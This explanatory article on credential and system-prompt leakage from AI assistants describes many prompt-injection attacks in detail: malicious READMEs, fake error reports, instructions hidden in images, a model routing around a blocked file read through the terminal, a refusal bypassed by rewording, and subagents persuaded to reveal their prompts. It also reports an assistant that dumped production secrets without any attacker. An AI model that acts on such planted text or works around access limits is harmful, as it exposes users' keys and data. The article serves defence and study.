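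A confirmation prompt is more reliable if the assistant cannot influence it. 1Password's new confirmation appears in a pop-up window that the browser assistant cannot see, so injected text cannot make the assistant click the button. Perplexity now lets users block the assistant from chosen sites. Zenity considers this the strongest of Perplexity's changes because the block applies regardless of what text is in the assistant's context. If 1Password had been blocked, the attack would have failed at the start. However, users have to add each site themselves, and someone who blocks the assistant from their inbox can no longer use it to summarise mail.

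Anthropic's classifier instead checks whether an action fits the request. Sharing an entire Drive clearly doesn't fit a request to summarise emails. Running a short script on the inbox page is harder to judge, because the assistant might need one to read the page.

### When the user asks the assistant to fetch a code

Sometimes the user wants the assistant to read a code. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to renew her library books. When it tries to sign in, the library emails her a code, and she tells the assistant to get it from her inbox. A model that refused to read any codes would fail at this reasonable task, but a classifier that compares the assistant's actions with the user's requests should allow the assistant to read this one.

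An attacker can exploit that permission by sending Maria an email claiming that the library now checks codes on a different page. The assistant may read this email while searching for the library's message. Maria has already asked the assistant to find a code and enter it, so the attacker only has to change where the assistant enters it.

It is therefore best to check where the code is being sent. A code is of little use to an attacker if the assistant can enter it only on the site that issued it. The harness could record the site where the sign-in began, allow the code only there, and ignore messages that arrived before the sign-in. If an attacker requested another code from the library at the same moment, the assistant might pick the wrong one, but the library's page would reject it. These checks would not depend on the model's judgement, but they would have to cover every channel through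 which the assistant can send data, including scripts. Matching a code to a site is also harder because a service's emails may come from a different domain than its website.

Sign-in links are harder to handle safely because the assistant has to open an address from an email to use one. An attacker can send a similar email while the assistant is waiting for the real one, with a link to a page they control. The harness would have to check each link against the addresses the real service uses.

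Anthropic's permissions guide requires the user's explicit consent in every mode before Claude enters potentially sensitive information on a website. That rule suits Maria's request, although the guide also describes a mode in which Claude does not pause to ask. The guide prohibits Claude from "completing instructions from emails or web content". Read strictly, this might rule out her request, since an email containing a code usually includes an instruction to enter it.

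Maria can make a sensible decision if the prompt shows who sent the code and the full address of the page where Claude will enter it. She could also open the library's email and type the code on the library's page herself, and then Claude would not need access to her inbox.

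## Tokens and configuration already in the model's context

An assistant with no access to an inbox or a password vault can still leak a credential that is already in its context. The attacker only has to get the model to repeat it, either in a reply or in the arguments of a tool call. The context usually contains the developer's instructions and tool descriptions too. These can leak the same way, though they are often much less useful to an attacker.

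### How a credential gets there

Credentials often enter the model's context because a user pastes them in. Someone who wants a coding assistant to test a connection to a payment service may include the key in the request because that is the quickest way to run the test.

As in the earlier example of the library's chatbot, developers also write credentials into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness puts at the start of the context. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common software risks, warns against this in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. A key in a tool definition is just as exposed. The definition gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments, and the harness normally includes it in the context even if the assistant never calls the tool.

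An MCP server often needs a key for the outside service it connects to. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) and Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* warn about keys in configuration files. The server can read its key from the file without the model receiving it. But if a tool stops working and the user asks why, the assistant may open the file, and its contents, including the key, then enter the context.

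Tools can also return credentials that nobody asked for. A program that fails to connect to a database may print the address it tried, including the password. This is convenient on a programmer's own screen, but when an assistant runs the program, the password enters the model's context.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) documents a case of this. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that equips an assistant for a particular job, and people share skills through public marketplaces. The researchers sampled 17,022 skills from one marketplace, SkillsMP, and ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake credentials. One skill, google-workspace, printed an OAuth access token and a refresh token, and the harness put both in the model's context. The researchers confirmed that an indirect prompt injection could then extract them.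 Leaking the refresh token makes this worse because it may remain useful after the access token expires.

This laboratory test used a publicly available skill and fake tokens. Chen and colleagues reported all the affected skills to the marketplace. Developers fixed 91.6% of the cases of keys written into the code, but that figure does not cover printed tokens.

It is less clear how common such leaks are. Chen and colleagues found 352 skills, 2.1% of their sample, that exposed sensitive information through logs, debugging output or similar channels. Li, Guo and colleagues examined all 48,682 skills on another marketplace, ClawHub, for *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026). They confirmed only 22 that printed a real secret, and estimated that there were about 125 more after finding six real leaks in a sample of 100 less obvious cases. That would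 bring the total to 0.3% of ClawHub's skills, with a wide margin of error.

The two teams studied different marketplaces and used different methods. Li and colleagues read the code and counted a skill only if it printed an actual secret value. Chen and colleagues ran the skills, which can reveal secrets that appear only at run time, and in some runs gave them hostile text asking for the key. Of the 437 skills they classed as vulnerable, 237 behaved normally until they processed such text. Their total therefore depends partly on how readily the model followed the injected instructions, and the share of skills that print secrets in ordinary use is probably lower than 2.1%.

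### One key in one session

Suppose Daniel, who grows apples, asks a coding assistant to write a program that texts him before a frost. He pastes in his key for a weather service. The program fails on its first run, the assistant corrects it, and Daniel then deletes the message with the key. Products differ in what they store, but the session could leave all of these copies:

| Copy | How it arose | After Daniel deletes his message |
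|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The harness saved the message so that Daniel could reopen the chat. | Disappears, perhaps after a delay |
| Model provider's logs | The harness sent the whole context at each step, and the provider recorded the requests. | Remains until the logs expire |
| Generated code | The model wrote the key into the program. | Remains |
| Tool result | The weather service rejected a request, and the error message quoted the full web address, including the key. | Remains as a separate entry in the chat |
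| Error log | The harness recorded the failed run. | Remains |
| Memory | The assistant saved a note about the weather service for later sessions. | Remains |
| Backup | Daniel's backup software copied the project folder. | Remains |

Deleting the message removes only the first copy. If Daniel continues the same chat, the error message returns the key to the model's context at every step. If he starts a new chat, the saved note may do the same. A web page about apple diseases that he asks the assistant to read next month could then contain an injection that extracts the key. By contrast, Li and colleagues point out that reading a secret in a log normally requires access to the file system.

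OWASP's separate list of risks for MCP, which is still in beta, puts this problem first. Its entry MCP01, "Token Mismanagement & Secret Exposure", covers hard-coded credentials, long-lived tokens, and secrets that remain in model memory or protocol logs. OWASP warns that attackers may retrieve them through prompt injection, a compromised context or debugging records. Microsoft's *MCP01*, a guide to the same entry, gives the older example of a password left in code on GitHub. Assistants add a memory and a context that an outsider may be able to query in plain language. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* lists conversations, uploaded documents and persistent memory as places where attackers may look for keys and passwords.

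Another entry, MCP10, covers contexts that several tasks, users or assistants share. If Daniel's assistant belonged to a growers' cooperative and kept one memory for all members, his key could appear in another member's session.

Copies of credentials can also spread beyond the owner's control. Chen and colleagues found hard-coded credentials in more than 50 forks (independent copies of a project that other people maintain) after developers had deleted them from the original skills. Trail of Bits warns that backups may also expose a settings file to the storage provider or, if the storage is misconfigured, to other customers.

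Daniel should therefore cancel the key at the weather service and create a new one. This makes every copy of the old key useless, including copies he doesn't know about. Closing the chat, or even his account with the assistant's provider, would not stop someone who already had the key. Deleting the copies is still worthwhile if the files contain other private information, but it cannot replace cancelling the key.

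### Tokens, system prompts and configuration

If a leaked token still works, the attacker can immediately do whatever it permits, without further help from the assistant. With Daniel's weather key, the attacker may only be able to use up his monthly allowance. The google-workspace tokens could let the attacker read someone's files or mail, depending on the access the user had approved.

A leaked system prompt is harmful in itself if it contains something confidential, such as a credential, a customer's details or an unpublished price list. Otherwise the harm depends on what the developer relied on the prompt to do. OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt sets a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and suggests that an attacker who learns the limit could get around it. But if the bank's payment system enforces the limit, knowing it doesn't help the attacker exceed it, and the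 bank might publish it anyway. Leaking the limit is dangerous only if the model alone enforces it, and in that case a customer could exceed it by accident without seeing the prompt.

Configuration includes the names of tools, the addresses of internal servers and the assistant's permissions. It can itself be confidential, for instance if a tool's name reveals an unannounced merger. Some web addresses also act as credentials. A signed link to a private file works for anyone who has it, so leaking the link gives away access just as leaking a token would.

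Most other configuration only helps with a later attack. OWASP's example is a prompt that names the type of database behind a tool, so the attacker knows which database attacks to try. Details of a tool's arguments can also help. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the attacker could read a skill's published instructions and so knew which arguments the assistant would fill in from outside text. The researchers selected 200 skills that automated checks had flagged as possibly unsafe and planted a harmless test command in content that the assistant read. The assistant ran the command with 97 of them, nearly always because its own command line executed the text before the skill started. The researchers did not repeat these laboratory tests with an attacker who lacked the instructions, so it is unclear how much that knowledge helped.

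Deployed assistants do disclose this kind of information. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, that they wanted to compare its system prompt with those of its subagents, the helper models that it delegates parts of a task to. Claude Code immediately gave them its prompt. The subagents refused at first, but Claude Code persuaded them to comply after the researchers told it to use an extraction strategy. The prompts described how the system divides its work and what each subagent may do. For example, the subagent that explores a project may read files but not change them.

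Zheng and colleagues do not report finding any credentials in these prompts. The explorer's prompt was close in meaning to text that others had recovered from Claude Code's downloadable software package, so anyone who unpacked the software could already have learned the prompt's contents. The researchers note that their results date from January 2026 and that providers may have changed their systems since. The disclosure was a demonstration and caused no direct harm, but they argue that a recovered prompt can help an attacker plan a more targeted attack.

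### Whether hiding the system prompt helps

OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control. It argues mainly that disclosure only exposes a mistake the developer has already made, such as storing a password in the prompt or relying on the model to control access to records. It adds that attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules by using the application and observing what it refuses to do.

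OWASP recommends keeping credentials in systems that the model does not directly access, and checking permissions with ordinary software that applies the same rule every time. An independent program should also inspect the model's output, because training does not guarantee how the model will behave. If parts of a job need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using a separate assistant for each part, with only the permissions that part requires.

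OWASP also tells developers to leave database names, user roles and permission structures out of the prompt, although it claims that disclosure is not the real risk. The two positions are consistent if these details give an attacker some help and the model doesn't need them.

Some evidence suggests that hiding the prompt makes attacks harder, even if it doesn't stop them all. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) reports that an existing extraction attack did worse on longer and more structured prompts, and when the system processed the model's output before showing it. A better attack might narrow the difference.

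Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of telling a model to keep its prompt secret. They gave prompts to four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and scored how closely the extracted text matched the original in meaning. The average score was 0.719 with no protection and 0.676 with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt, a 6.0% reduction. A much longer instruction that described known extraction techniques lowered the score to 0.587, 18.4% below the unprotected score. For Claude Opus 4.5, the simple instruction slightly raised the score, from 0.600 to 0.616.

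These scores may understate the protection for an exact string and overstate it for general information. A paraphrase is enough to tell an attacker which tools an assistant has, whereas a key with one wrong character is useless. Still, nobody should rely on the need for an exact copy to protect a key. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports that 296 of 363 models leaked an exact 16-character secret.

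In a wider test of 41 models by Zheng and colleagues, extracting a hidden prompt took an average of 4.8 conversational turns for closed commercial models and 1.3 for modified versions of open models. Some of the answers may have described a model's training instead of a hidden prompt, because the researchers had no original text for most of these models and judged success by whether repeated answers agreed. If the turn counts are roughly right, an attacker needs only a few more messages to extract a prompt from the protected commercial models, though those messages give the operator more chances to notice the attempt.

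For a popular product, only one person has to extract the prompt. Serpa and colleagues describe public collections of system prompts from Cursor, Replit and more than 30 other AI products, including details of how their tools are connected. A later attacker can read the prompt there without sending the assistant a message. The objection is stronger for a small company's internal assistant, because nobody has published its prompt and an attacker may get only a few attempts.

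Hiding a system prompt is reasonable if it takes little effort, but the system should remain safe if the prompt becomes public. xAI has published Grok's system prompt. A company can do this safely only if the prompt contains no credentials and the company can accept that attackers will read its rules.

### What a session without tokens still reveals

Developers can keep every credential out of the context, but some configuration has to be there. To call a tool, a model needs its name and arguments and some description of what the tool does. If the assistant writes its own web requests, it also needs the addresses of the services.

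Suppose a museum's website has a ticket assistant with no keys in its context. A visitor asks what it can do, and it lists its tools, including a refund tool that only staff can use. Employees in the museum's office use an assistant with the same tools and more permissions. The visitor could then send the office a message containing an injection that asks for a refund and names the tool. This attack does not require a stolen credential, because the employees' assistant is already signed in.

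Failed requests can reveal configuration too. A reply of "permission denied" may confirm that a record exists, while "not found" suggests that it does not. Kenney and colleagues saw a related case while testing their company's credential broker. The code in the session had only the name of a connection to an economic-data service, and the broker was supposed to add the key. Someone had set up the connection incorrectly, so the service rejected the request and replied that a variable called "api_key" was missing. No credential leaked, but the reply showed how the service receives its key and that this connection was not working.

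The information had little value in that case because users of a public data service need to know how to send their keys. But an internal payment system could return an equally detailed error to an assistant that talks to strangers. The assistant's developers can shorten the message the model receives and keep the full version in a log for staff. They can also remove tools the assistant does not need. The museum's ticket assistant, for example, has no use for a refund tool that only employees may operate, and it could not have described the tool to the visitor without the definition in its context.

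## Environment variables and secret files on a developer's machine

A coding assistant usually runs on a computer that already holds working credentials, because the software its user is writing needs them. If the assistant has a shell, a program that runs typed commands, injected text can make it find those credentials even if the user never pasted them into the conversation.

### How keys come within an assistant's reach

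Suppose Ines runs a ferry timetable website that gets its maps from a company that charges for each use. If she wrote her API key for the maps into the program, everyone with a copy of the code would have the key too. Instead, the program gets the key from the operating system by reading an environment variable called MAP_KEY, which is set separately on each computer. Ines can then publish the code, and she can replace the key without editing the program.

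Setting the variables by hand every time is tedious, so many developers keep them in a file named .env in the project folder. Each line contains a name and a value, usually in plain text, and the program loads them when it starts. Developers also list the file in .gitignore, which tells Git, the software that records and shares versions of code, to leave it out. This helps keep the key off GitHub, but it doesn't limit which programs can open the file on Ines's computer.

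When one program (the parent) starts another (the child), the child inherits a copy of the parent's environment variables unless the parent specifies different ones. If Ines sets MAP_KEY in a terminal window and starts her assistant there, the harness receives the key. The harness passes it to every command it runs, and those commands pass it to any programs they start. A child that deletes its own copy does not affect the parent's. The key enters the model's context only if a command prints it and the harness adds the output.

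The assistant's access to files is just as broad. On most desktop systems, a program's access to a file depends mainly on the user account running the program. The assistant's commands run under Ines's account, so they can normally open the .env files of her other projects, her saved cloud credentials and the private key she uses to sign in to servers.

Some of these credentials are there for the assistant to use. In TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025*, Eric Fourrier, GitGuardian's chief executive, says that assistants need local credentials to work across systems. GitGuardian also found that the instructions for MCP servers often recommend putting keys in configuration files, a practice that contributed to the exposure of more than 24,000 secrets.

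### From a project description to a stolen key

*Stealing Environment Keys from Cursor IDE with a Malicious README* (Odson and Morris, 2026) describes, from beginning to end, a demonstrated theft in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. The researchers published it on May 27 through 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that investigates flaws in AI systems.

1. The attacker publishes a project on GitHub. Its README, the file that introduces a project to newcomers, describes an error and gives steps for fixing it.
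2. A developer gives Cursor a link to the project. The harness fetches the README and adds it to the context.
3. The model follows the README and produces a tool call that lists the environment variables. The developer has already permitted this type of command, so the harness runs it.
4. The command prints the variables it has inherited, including an API key, and the harness adds them to the context.
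5. The model picks out the key and produces a second tool call, which opens a page on the attacker's server in the developer's browser. The page's address contains the key, and the server records it.

The developer sees a new browser tab, but by then the attacker has the key. Odson and Morris describe refining the wording of such an injection until it works, so their demonstration shows that Cursor can leak a key but doesn't measure how often it would. They report no fix because, in their view, there is no single bug to patch. The attack combines the model's vulnerability to injected text with permissions that are too broad.

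### Error messages as instructions

Even a developer who never opens strangers' projects can expose an assistant to text that strangers wrote. Sentry, a widely used service, collects error reports from websites and apps. A website's public code has to include a credential called a DSN so that visitors' browsers can send these reports. Anyone can use the DSN to submit reports, but not to read them, and Sentry considers it safe to publish.

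Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 9, 2026) shows how an attacker can use a Sentry DSN to submit a false error report. The report is laid out to look like one of Sentry's own and includes advice on how to solve the problem. When a developer asks a coding assistant to fix the open errors, the assistant retrieves the report through Sentry's MCP server and follows the advice, running a software package chosen by the attacker. The package runs with the developer's privileges and can collect environment variables and Git credentials and send them to the attacker.

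Tenet found 2,388 organisations with DSNs that would accept such reports. The attack could work only at those where a developer has also connected an assistant to Sentry. The evidence that assistants would run the package is stronger. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, including one at a Fortune 100 technology firm.

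Tenet reported that the attack had an 85% success rate across popular assistants including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) notes that the assistants ran the code even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. That instruction helps only if the model treats the report as untrusted, and the report looked like output from a tool the developer had chosen. Tenet told Sentry about the problem on June 3, and Sentry added a content filter. SC Media describes a broader fix as difficult because the fault lies in how assistants treat the text they receive.

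0DIN's next demonstration, *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), published on June 25, used a project with no malicious code and no text that looked like an attack. The researchers asked Claude Code to get the project running. The software stopped with an error message that named a set-up command, and Claude Code ran the command. The set-up script then fetched a line of text from an internet directory record that the researchers controlled, and executed it. This gave them a remote shell under the developer's account, with access to every key in the environment.

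The model encountered only an ordinary error with an ordinary fix, and nothing that looked like theft. A human developer who followed the same instructions would have run the same script, so this is partly the old risk of installing a stranger's software. But an assistant can run the script without anyone reading it first.

Hall and Engelbrecht want assistants to show what a set-up command will do, including anything its scripts download. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* repeats this advice and mentions no change to Claude Code. Even a tool that followed the advice could miss the attack, because the attacker can edit the directory record at any time. To prevent this, the harness would have to run exactly the text it had shown the user instead of fetching it again.

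### The same model in three harnesses

In July 2026, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri–Kansas City demonstrated an attack they called Ghostcommit. The attacker submits a pull request, a proposal to change a project, that adds an image with instructions written in it and a file of project conventions that refers the assistant to the image. Assistants routinely read such convention files. After the project's maintainers accept the changes, an assistant working on an unrelated task reads the image, opens the .env file and writes its contents into the source code in a disguised form. Anyone who can read the code can then recover the credentials.

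A careful reviewer could open the image and reject the changes. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the researchers examined 6,480 pull requests to 300 of the most active public projects and found that 73% of those accepted had received no substantive review from a person or a program.

The researchers also ran the attack with the same model in different harnesses. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet copied the secrets into the code in Cursor and in Google's Antigravity. In Claude Code, it read the same instructions but refused, on the ground that leaking secrets was inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried, and they concluded that the choice of harness mattered more than the choice of model.

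Ghostcommit shows that a harness can change whether a model leaks a secret, but it doesn't give a reliable ranking of the three products. Malwarebytes doesn't report the number of runs for any combination, and a model can refuse once and comply the next time. Small details of a test can also change the outcome. Contrast Security, which sells software security tools, says a single directory name contaminated one of its experiments with coding assistants, and argues that most published research does not control for such cues.

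In Malwarebytes' account, the refusal came from the model rather than from Claude Code, the harness it ran in, although the harness's instructions may have made it more likely. Such a refusal protects credentials only when the model can recognise a theft. In 0DIN's test, Claude Code ran the harmful set-up script because nothing in the model's context looked like a theft.

### Why command approval wears away

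Most coding assistants can ask the user before they run a command. Cursor lets the user run the command once or also add it to a list of permitted commands. A developer who sees dozens of these requests in an afternoon, most of them for harmless tasks such as showing a folder's contents, has a good reason to use the list.

An entry on the list can cover more than the user intended. Odson and Morris found that Cursor sometimes ran a simple command directly and sometimes passed it as text to a second shell program. If the user permitted the second form, Cursor recorded only the shell program's name and how it was called, then treated any text passed to that program as already approved. Agreeing to list a folder in this form therefore approved almost everything a terminal can do, including printing the environment variables. Odson and Morris believe that many users have this permission on their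 lists, but they did not count them.

The same thing can happen with any program that runs other programs. Suppose Ines permanently allows her assistant to run the website's tests. The assistant can also edit the tests, so in practice she has allowed it to run any code it writes in them.

When a user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the approved command word for word in a settings file in the project folder, along with any password the command contains. Apiiro, an application security company, found 104,185 public copies of these files on GitHub. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that they contained 2,539 sensitive secrets across 1,994 projects, including a database company's own administrator key. Claude Code adds the file to the user's global list of files for Git to ignore, but that list isn't copied to other computers with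 the project and has no effect on files that have already been committed.

Nobody attacked these developers. They had approved the commands, and either they or Claude Code then published the file. Anthropic said it was looking into ways to prevent this. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Claude Code помог опубликовать тысячи паролей и ключей доступа на GitHub* (2026) that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, also recommended the product's Auto mode as safer than permission lists that users maintain by hand.

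Some products let the model decide which commands need human review, as Antigravity does under the settings it recommends to new users. Injected text that is already steering the model can influence that decision too. Antigravity also lets a user run several assistants at once and check on them occasionally, so the user may not be watching when a command should be reviewed.

Approval also does not help if the harness runs a program without any request from the model. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes real malware that exploits this. It adds a separate settings file to a project for each of several popular tools, and each file makes its tool run the malware automatically. Claude Code runs it as soon as a session opens in that project. This is not prompt injection, since the model does not have to read or obey anything. A developer who has learned to distrust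 strange README files may still not think to check a project's settings.

### File rules and sandboxes

A developer can also forbid the assistant to open certain files. Google's Antigravity does this by default for files listed in a project's .gitignore, which normally include .env. PromptArmor, a company that assesses the risks of AI products, tested this rule in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, published within days of the product's launch in November 2025 (linked in Willison, 2025).

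In PromptArmor's demonstration, a developer asks Antigravity to help connect an application to a payment system and gives it a guide found online. The guide contains an injection in one-point type, halfway down. The injection presents the theft as using a helpful tool that needs code and credentials from the project. Google's model Gemini tries to open .env with Antigravity's file reader, but the harness blocks it. Gemini then prints the file in the terminal, where that block does not apply. A second assistant, which operates the browser, sends the stolen values to a public logging site by opening a web address that contains them. Antigravity has a list of sites that this assistant may visit, but Google had included the logging site by default.

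Google's rule therefore covered only one tool, when it needed to protect the file itself. Because Google already warned new users that data could leak this way, PromptArmor published its findings without first reporting the flaw privately. CovertSwarm, a security-testing company, later ran its own tests and found that the weaknesses remained.

A sandbox is harder to get around because the operating system enforces it. It restricts which files a command can open and which network connections it can make, and the same limits apply to every program the command starts. If a sandbox hides .env, neither a file reader nor a terminal command can open it. A container or a separate virtual machine goes further by giving the assistant its own system, without the developer's other projects and saved sign-ins.

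This separation does not protect credentials that somebody puts inside the sandbox. Devin, a coding assistant made by Cognition, works on its own machine in the cloud. Its users can store keys in a built-in secrets manager, which supplies them to that machine as environment variables. Rehberger tested it in April 2025 and published the results that August in Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*. He planted instructions in a GitHub issue and asked Devin to investigate it, and Devin sent its environment variables to his server. Its first attempts failed with errors, but it corrected the request without help. In other tests, it leaked secrets by opening a web page or displaying an image, and it pasted tokens for Slack and the project-tracking service Jira into an outside website.

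Devin's machine had unrestricted internet access by default, so Devin could send data out from its terminal and its browser. The leak through an image worked without that access, because the user's browser fetched the image to display it in the chat window. An attempt to leak data through Slack's automatic link previews failed, apparently because Cognition had turned previews off for Devin's messages. Rehberger reported the flaws on April 6, 2025. Cognition acknowledged the report within days but did not answer his later questions about a fix, and he had no fix to announce when he published.

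Rehberger found the same weakness in OpenHands, which runs in a container, and described it in Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*. He used text planted on a web page to target a GitHub token in the container's environment. OpenHands was harder to attack than Devin. At first the model refused to handle the token, and the harness removed the token from anything it displayed. Rehberger got past the refusal by describing the target less directly. The harness recognised the token only in its original form, so it missed an altered version, which was sent out in the address of an image. He reported the flaw on March 13, 2025, and had seen no fix when he published on August 9. The developers replied to him that day.

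To protect Ines's map key with a sandbox, the harness would have to hide the .env file and remove MAP_KEY from the environment it passes to each command, because hiding the file does not remove a variable the harness has already inherited. But the website cannot show maps without a key, and an assistant that cannot run the website is less useful. Ines could give the sandbox a separate test key with a low spending limit, so a thief would gain little. Alternatively, a credential broker outside the sandbox could add the real key to the website's requests.

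Blocking network access would have stopped the requests that Devin's machine sent to Rehberger's server, but not the leak through an image in the chat. Rehberger therefore recommends restricting internet access by default and blocking images from untrusted sites in the chat window. Neither measure would have stopped Ghostcommit, because the assistant only had to write to a source file, which is a normal part of its use, and the developer published the result. Odson and Morris add that people switch off sandboxes that get in their way.

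### A leak with no attacker

Udinmwen (2026) reported in November, in *'I leaked secrets'*, that a coding assistant had exposed production passwords and tokens for a personnel system, although no attacker had planted any instructions. The assistant read an entire configuration file in each of 10 sessions. During a routine code review, it could not find the file, so it printed all of the computer's environment variables instead.

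The account seems to come from NordLayer, since TechRadar tags the article with the names of the company and its product AI Scout. NordLayer sells network security, so it has an interest in publicising such stories. The assistant's "confession" is also weak evidence by itself, because a model can describe its own actions incorrectly. A log of its commands would be more reliable. Still, the behaviour is plausible, because printing all the variables is a quick way to find out why a setting is missing, and many programmers do it themselves.

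Keeping secrets out of the environment would have prevented both this leak and the theft from Cursor. Detecting injections would not have prevented this leak, because there was no injection. A rule against sending data to unfamiliar websites would not have helped either, if the passwords only went into the assistant's context and from there to the company that runs the model.

The assistant probably did not need the values. When a program cannot connect to its database, it helps to know whether the password variable exists and whether its name is spelled correctly. A harness could remove the values from the environment of the assistant's commands and provide a separate tool that lists the variables' names and reports which ones are empty. Ines's assistant could then tell her, without reading the key, that she had typed MAPKEY instead of MAP_KEY.

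## Secrets in automated build and review pipelines

Ines's coding assistant runs on her own computer, so she can see what it is doing. Many software projects also run assistants on hosted machines that start automatically when somebody reports a bug or proposes a change. Nobody watches these assistants work, and the machines may hold the keys the project uses to publish its software.

### How a job gets its keys

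A build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test, package and publish software. Suppose Ines puts her timetable program on GitHub and uses GitHub Actions, the site's pipeline service. For each job, she writes the steps and the event that triggers them. The event might be a pull request, a set time, or a new issue, which is a bug report or request that anyone with a GitHub account can post on a public project. When the event occurs, GitHub starts a temporary machine, called a runner, to carry out the steps.

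Some steps need credentials. People download Ines's program from a service called a package registry, and a job that publishes a new version there needs a token to prove that it is acting for her. She stores this token in GitHub's settings as a "secret", and GitHub supplies it to the jobs configured to use it, often as an environment variable. GitHub also gives each job a temporary token for working on the project, such as labeling an issue or posting a comment.

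A stranger's pull request can contain code that an automated job would run. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* points out that GitHub therefore withholds secrets by default from jobs started by pull requests from forks. Issues seemed less dangerous because they contain only text, and a job started by a new issue can receive secrets.

If Ines adds an assistant to sort her issues, that text becomes dangerous because the harness puts each stranger's title and description into the context of a model that may be able to run commands. No user is present to approve those commands, so the harness needs rules set in advance for which ones to allow. Aikido, a security company, found this pattern in real projects and named it PromptPwnd. According to CyberScoop, it affected tools from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub.

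### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control, which he developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists the three products they demonstrated it on. The attack needs no outside server, because the attacker can both post the injection and read the stolen credential on GitHub.

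Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. The researchers put instructions in a pull request's title that made the assistant run commands and post its own Anthropic API key as a comment. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows triggered by pull requests from forks, so a stranger could do this only where a project had chosen a trigger that supplies them. Anthropic paid a $100 bounty and updated its documentation.

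Google's Gemini CLI Action answers issues, and its harness included the issue's title and text in the model's context. The researchers used the title and follow-up posts to make the assistant publish its Gemini API key on the issue page. Google paid $1,337, according to the copy of Guan's account on ThreatCluster.

GitHub's Copilot Agent takes an issue and writes a pull request to resolve it. A person has to assign the issue first but may not notice instructions hidden in it. GitHub had added three protections outside the model, which filtered the environment, scanned for secrets and restricted network access, but Guan still got credentials out. Digital Today reports that GitHub's bounty was $500.

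The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public catalogue number administrators use to track a flaw. A project that had set its pipeline to use an older version of one of these tools would therefore have had little reason to update it.

### Novee's findings and the vendors' replies

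Elad Meged of Novee Security tested the assistants that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run on their own GitHub projects. He used the default settings, so the companies could not blame a customer's mistake. He presented the full attacks at Black Hat in August 2026.

Anthropic's Claude Code Action runs Claude Code inside a pipeline. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes three flaws that Meged found, each after Anthropic had patched the previous one. Initially, the harness ran 23 security checks on every command. The checks treated one option of a Git command as harmless text, but Git ran the program named in that option, which let Meged execute any code on the runner. After Anthropic removed shell access, he extracted secrets with commands that the harness approved automatically because they only read files. His last method sent secrets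 out through public download counters on Hugging Face.

Google's harness for Gemini CLI kept credentials in a parent program and removed them from the environment of the child program that ran the assistant's commands, but the child could read the parent's environment through the operating system. Google's recommended settings also restricted which commands the assistant could use, but the harness did not enforce that restriction when it ran them.

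OpenAI ran Codex in two passes to find duplicate issues, and both passes shared a folder. The first pass handled text written by a stranger, and the second had more authority. Injected text could make the first pass write to AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that Codex loads when it starts. The second pass would then follow the attacker's instructions as if the project's developers had written them.

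Meged argues that prompt injection was only the way these attacks were delivered, and that the flaw was in how the harness combined its decisions. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he describes a harness that approves a command because it looks safe, then publishes the output by default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," he says, but together they expose the secret. He wants harnesses to check again whenever a later stage uses an earlier stage's result.

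This fits Codex well, since letting an assistant write a file and loading project instructions are both normal. It fits some of the other flaws less well, because the Git check was wrong by itself and a restriction that the harness doesn't enforce is an ordinary bug. Still, the repeated failures at Anthropic support Meged's advice to follow a secret through the whole pipeline. Microsoft found a similar gap in Claude Code Action. The harness could remove credentials from the environment of shell commands, but the file-reading tool lacked that protection and could read the Anthropic API key.

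Anthropic paid a bounty in each round, issued several patches and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316. Meged says the fixes were not inadequate or lazy, but he objects that paying for one bug at a time makes the underlying weakness look solved. Google rated its flaw 10.0, the highest score on the standard severity scale, and called its advisory an update to the "trust model". It released the changes in Gemini CLI 0.39.1, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208*. OpenAI split the two passes into isolated jobs.

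Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the flaws. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, adds that other organisations with similar multi-stage pipelines may still be vulnerable to the Codex attack, because OpenAI changed only its own pipeline. SC Media reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public projects.

### From a public issue to a Google Cloud project

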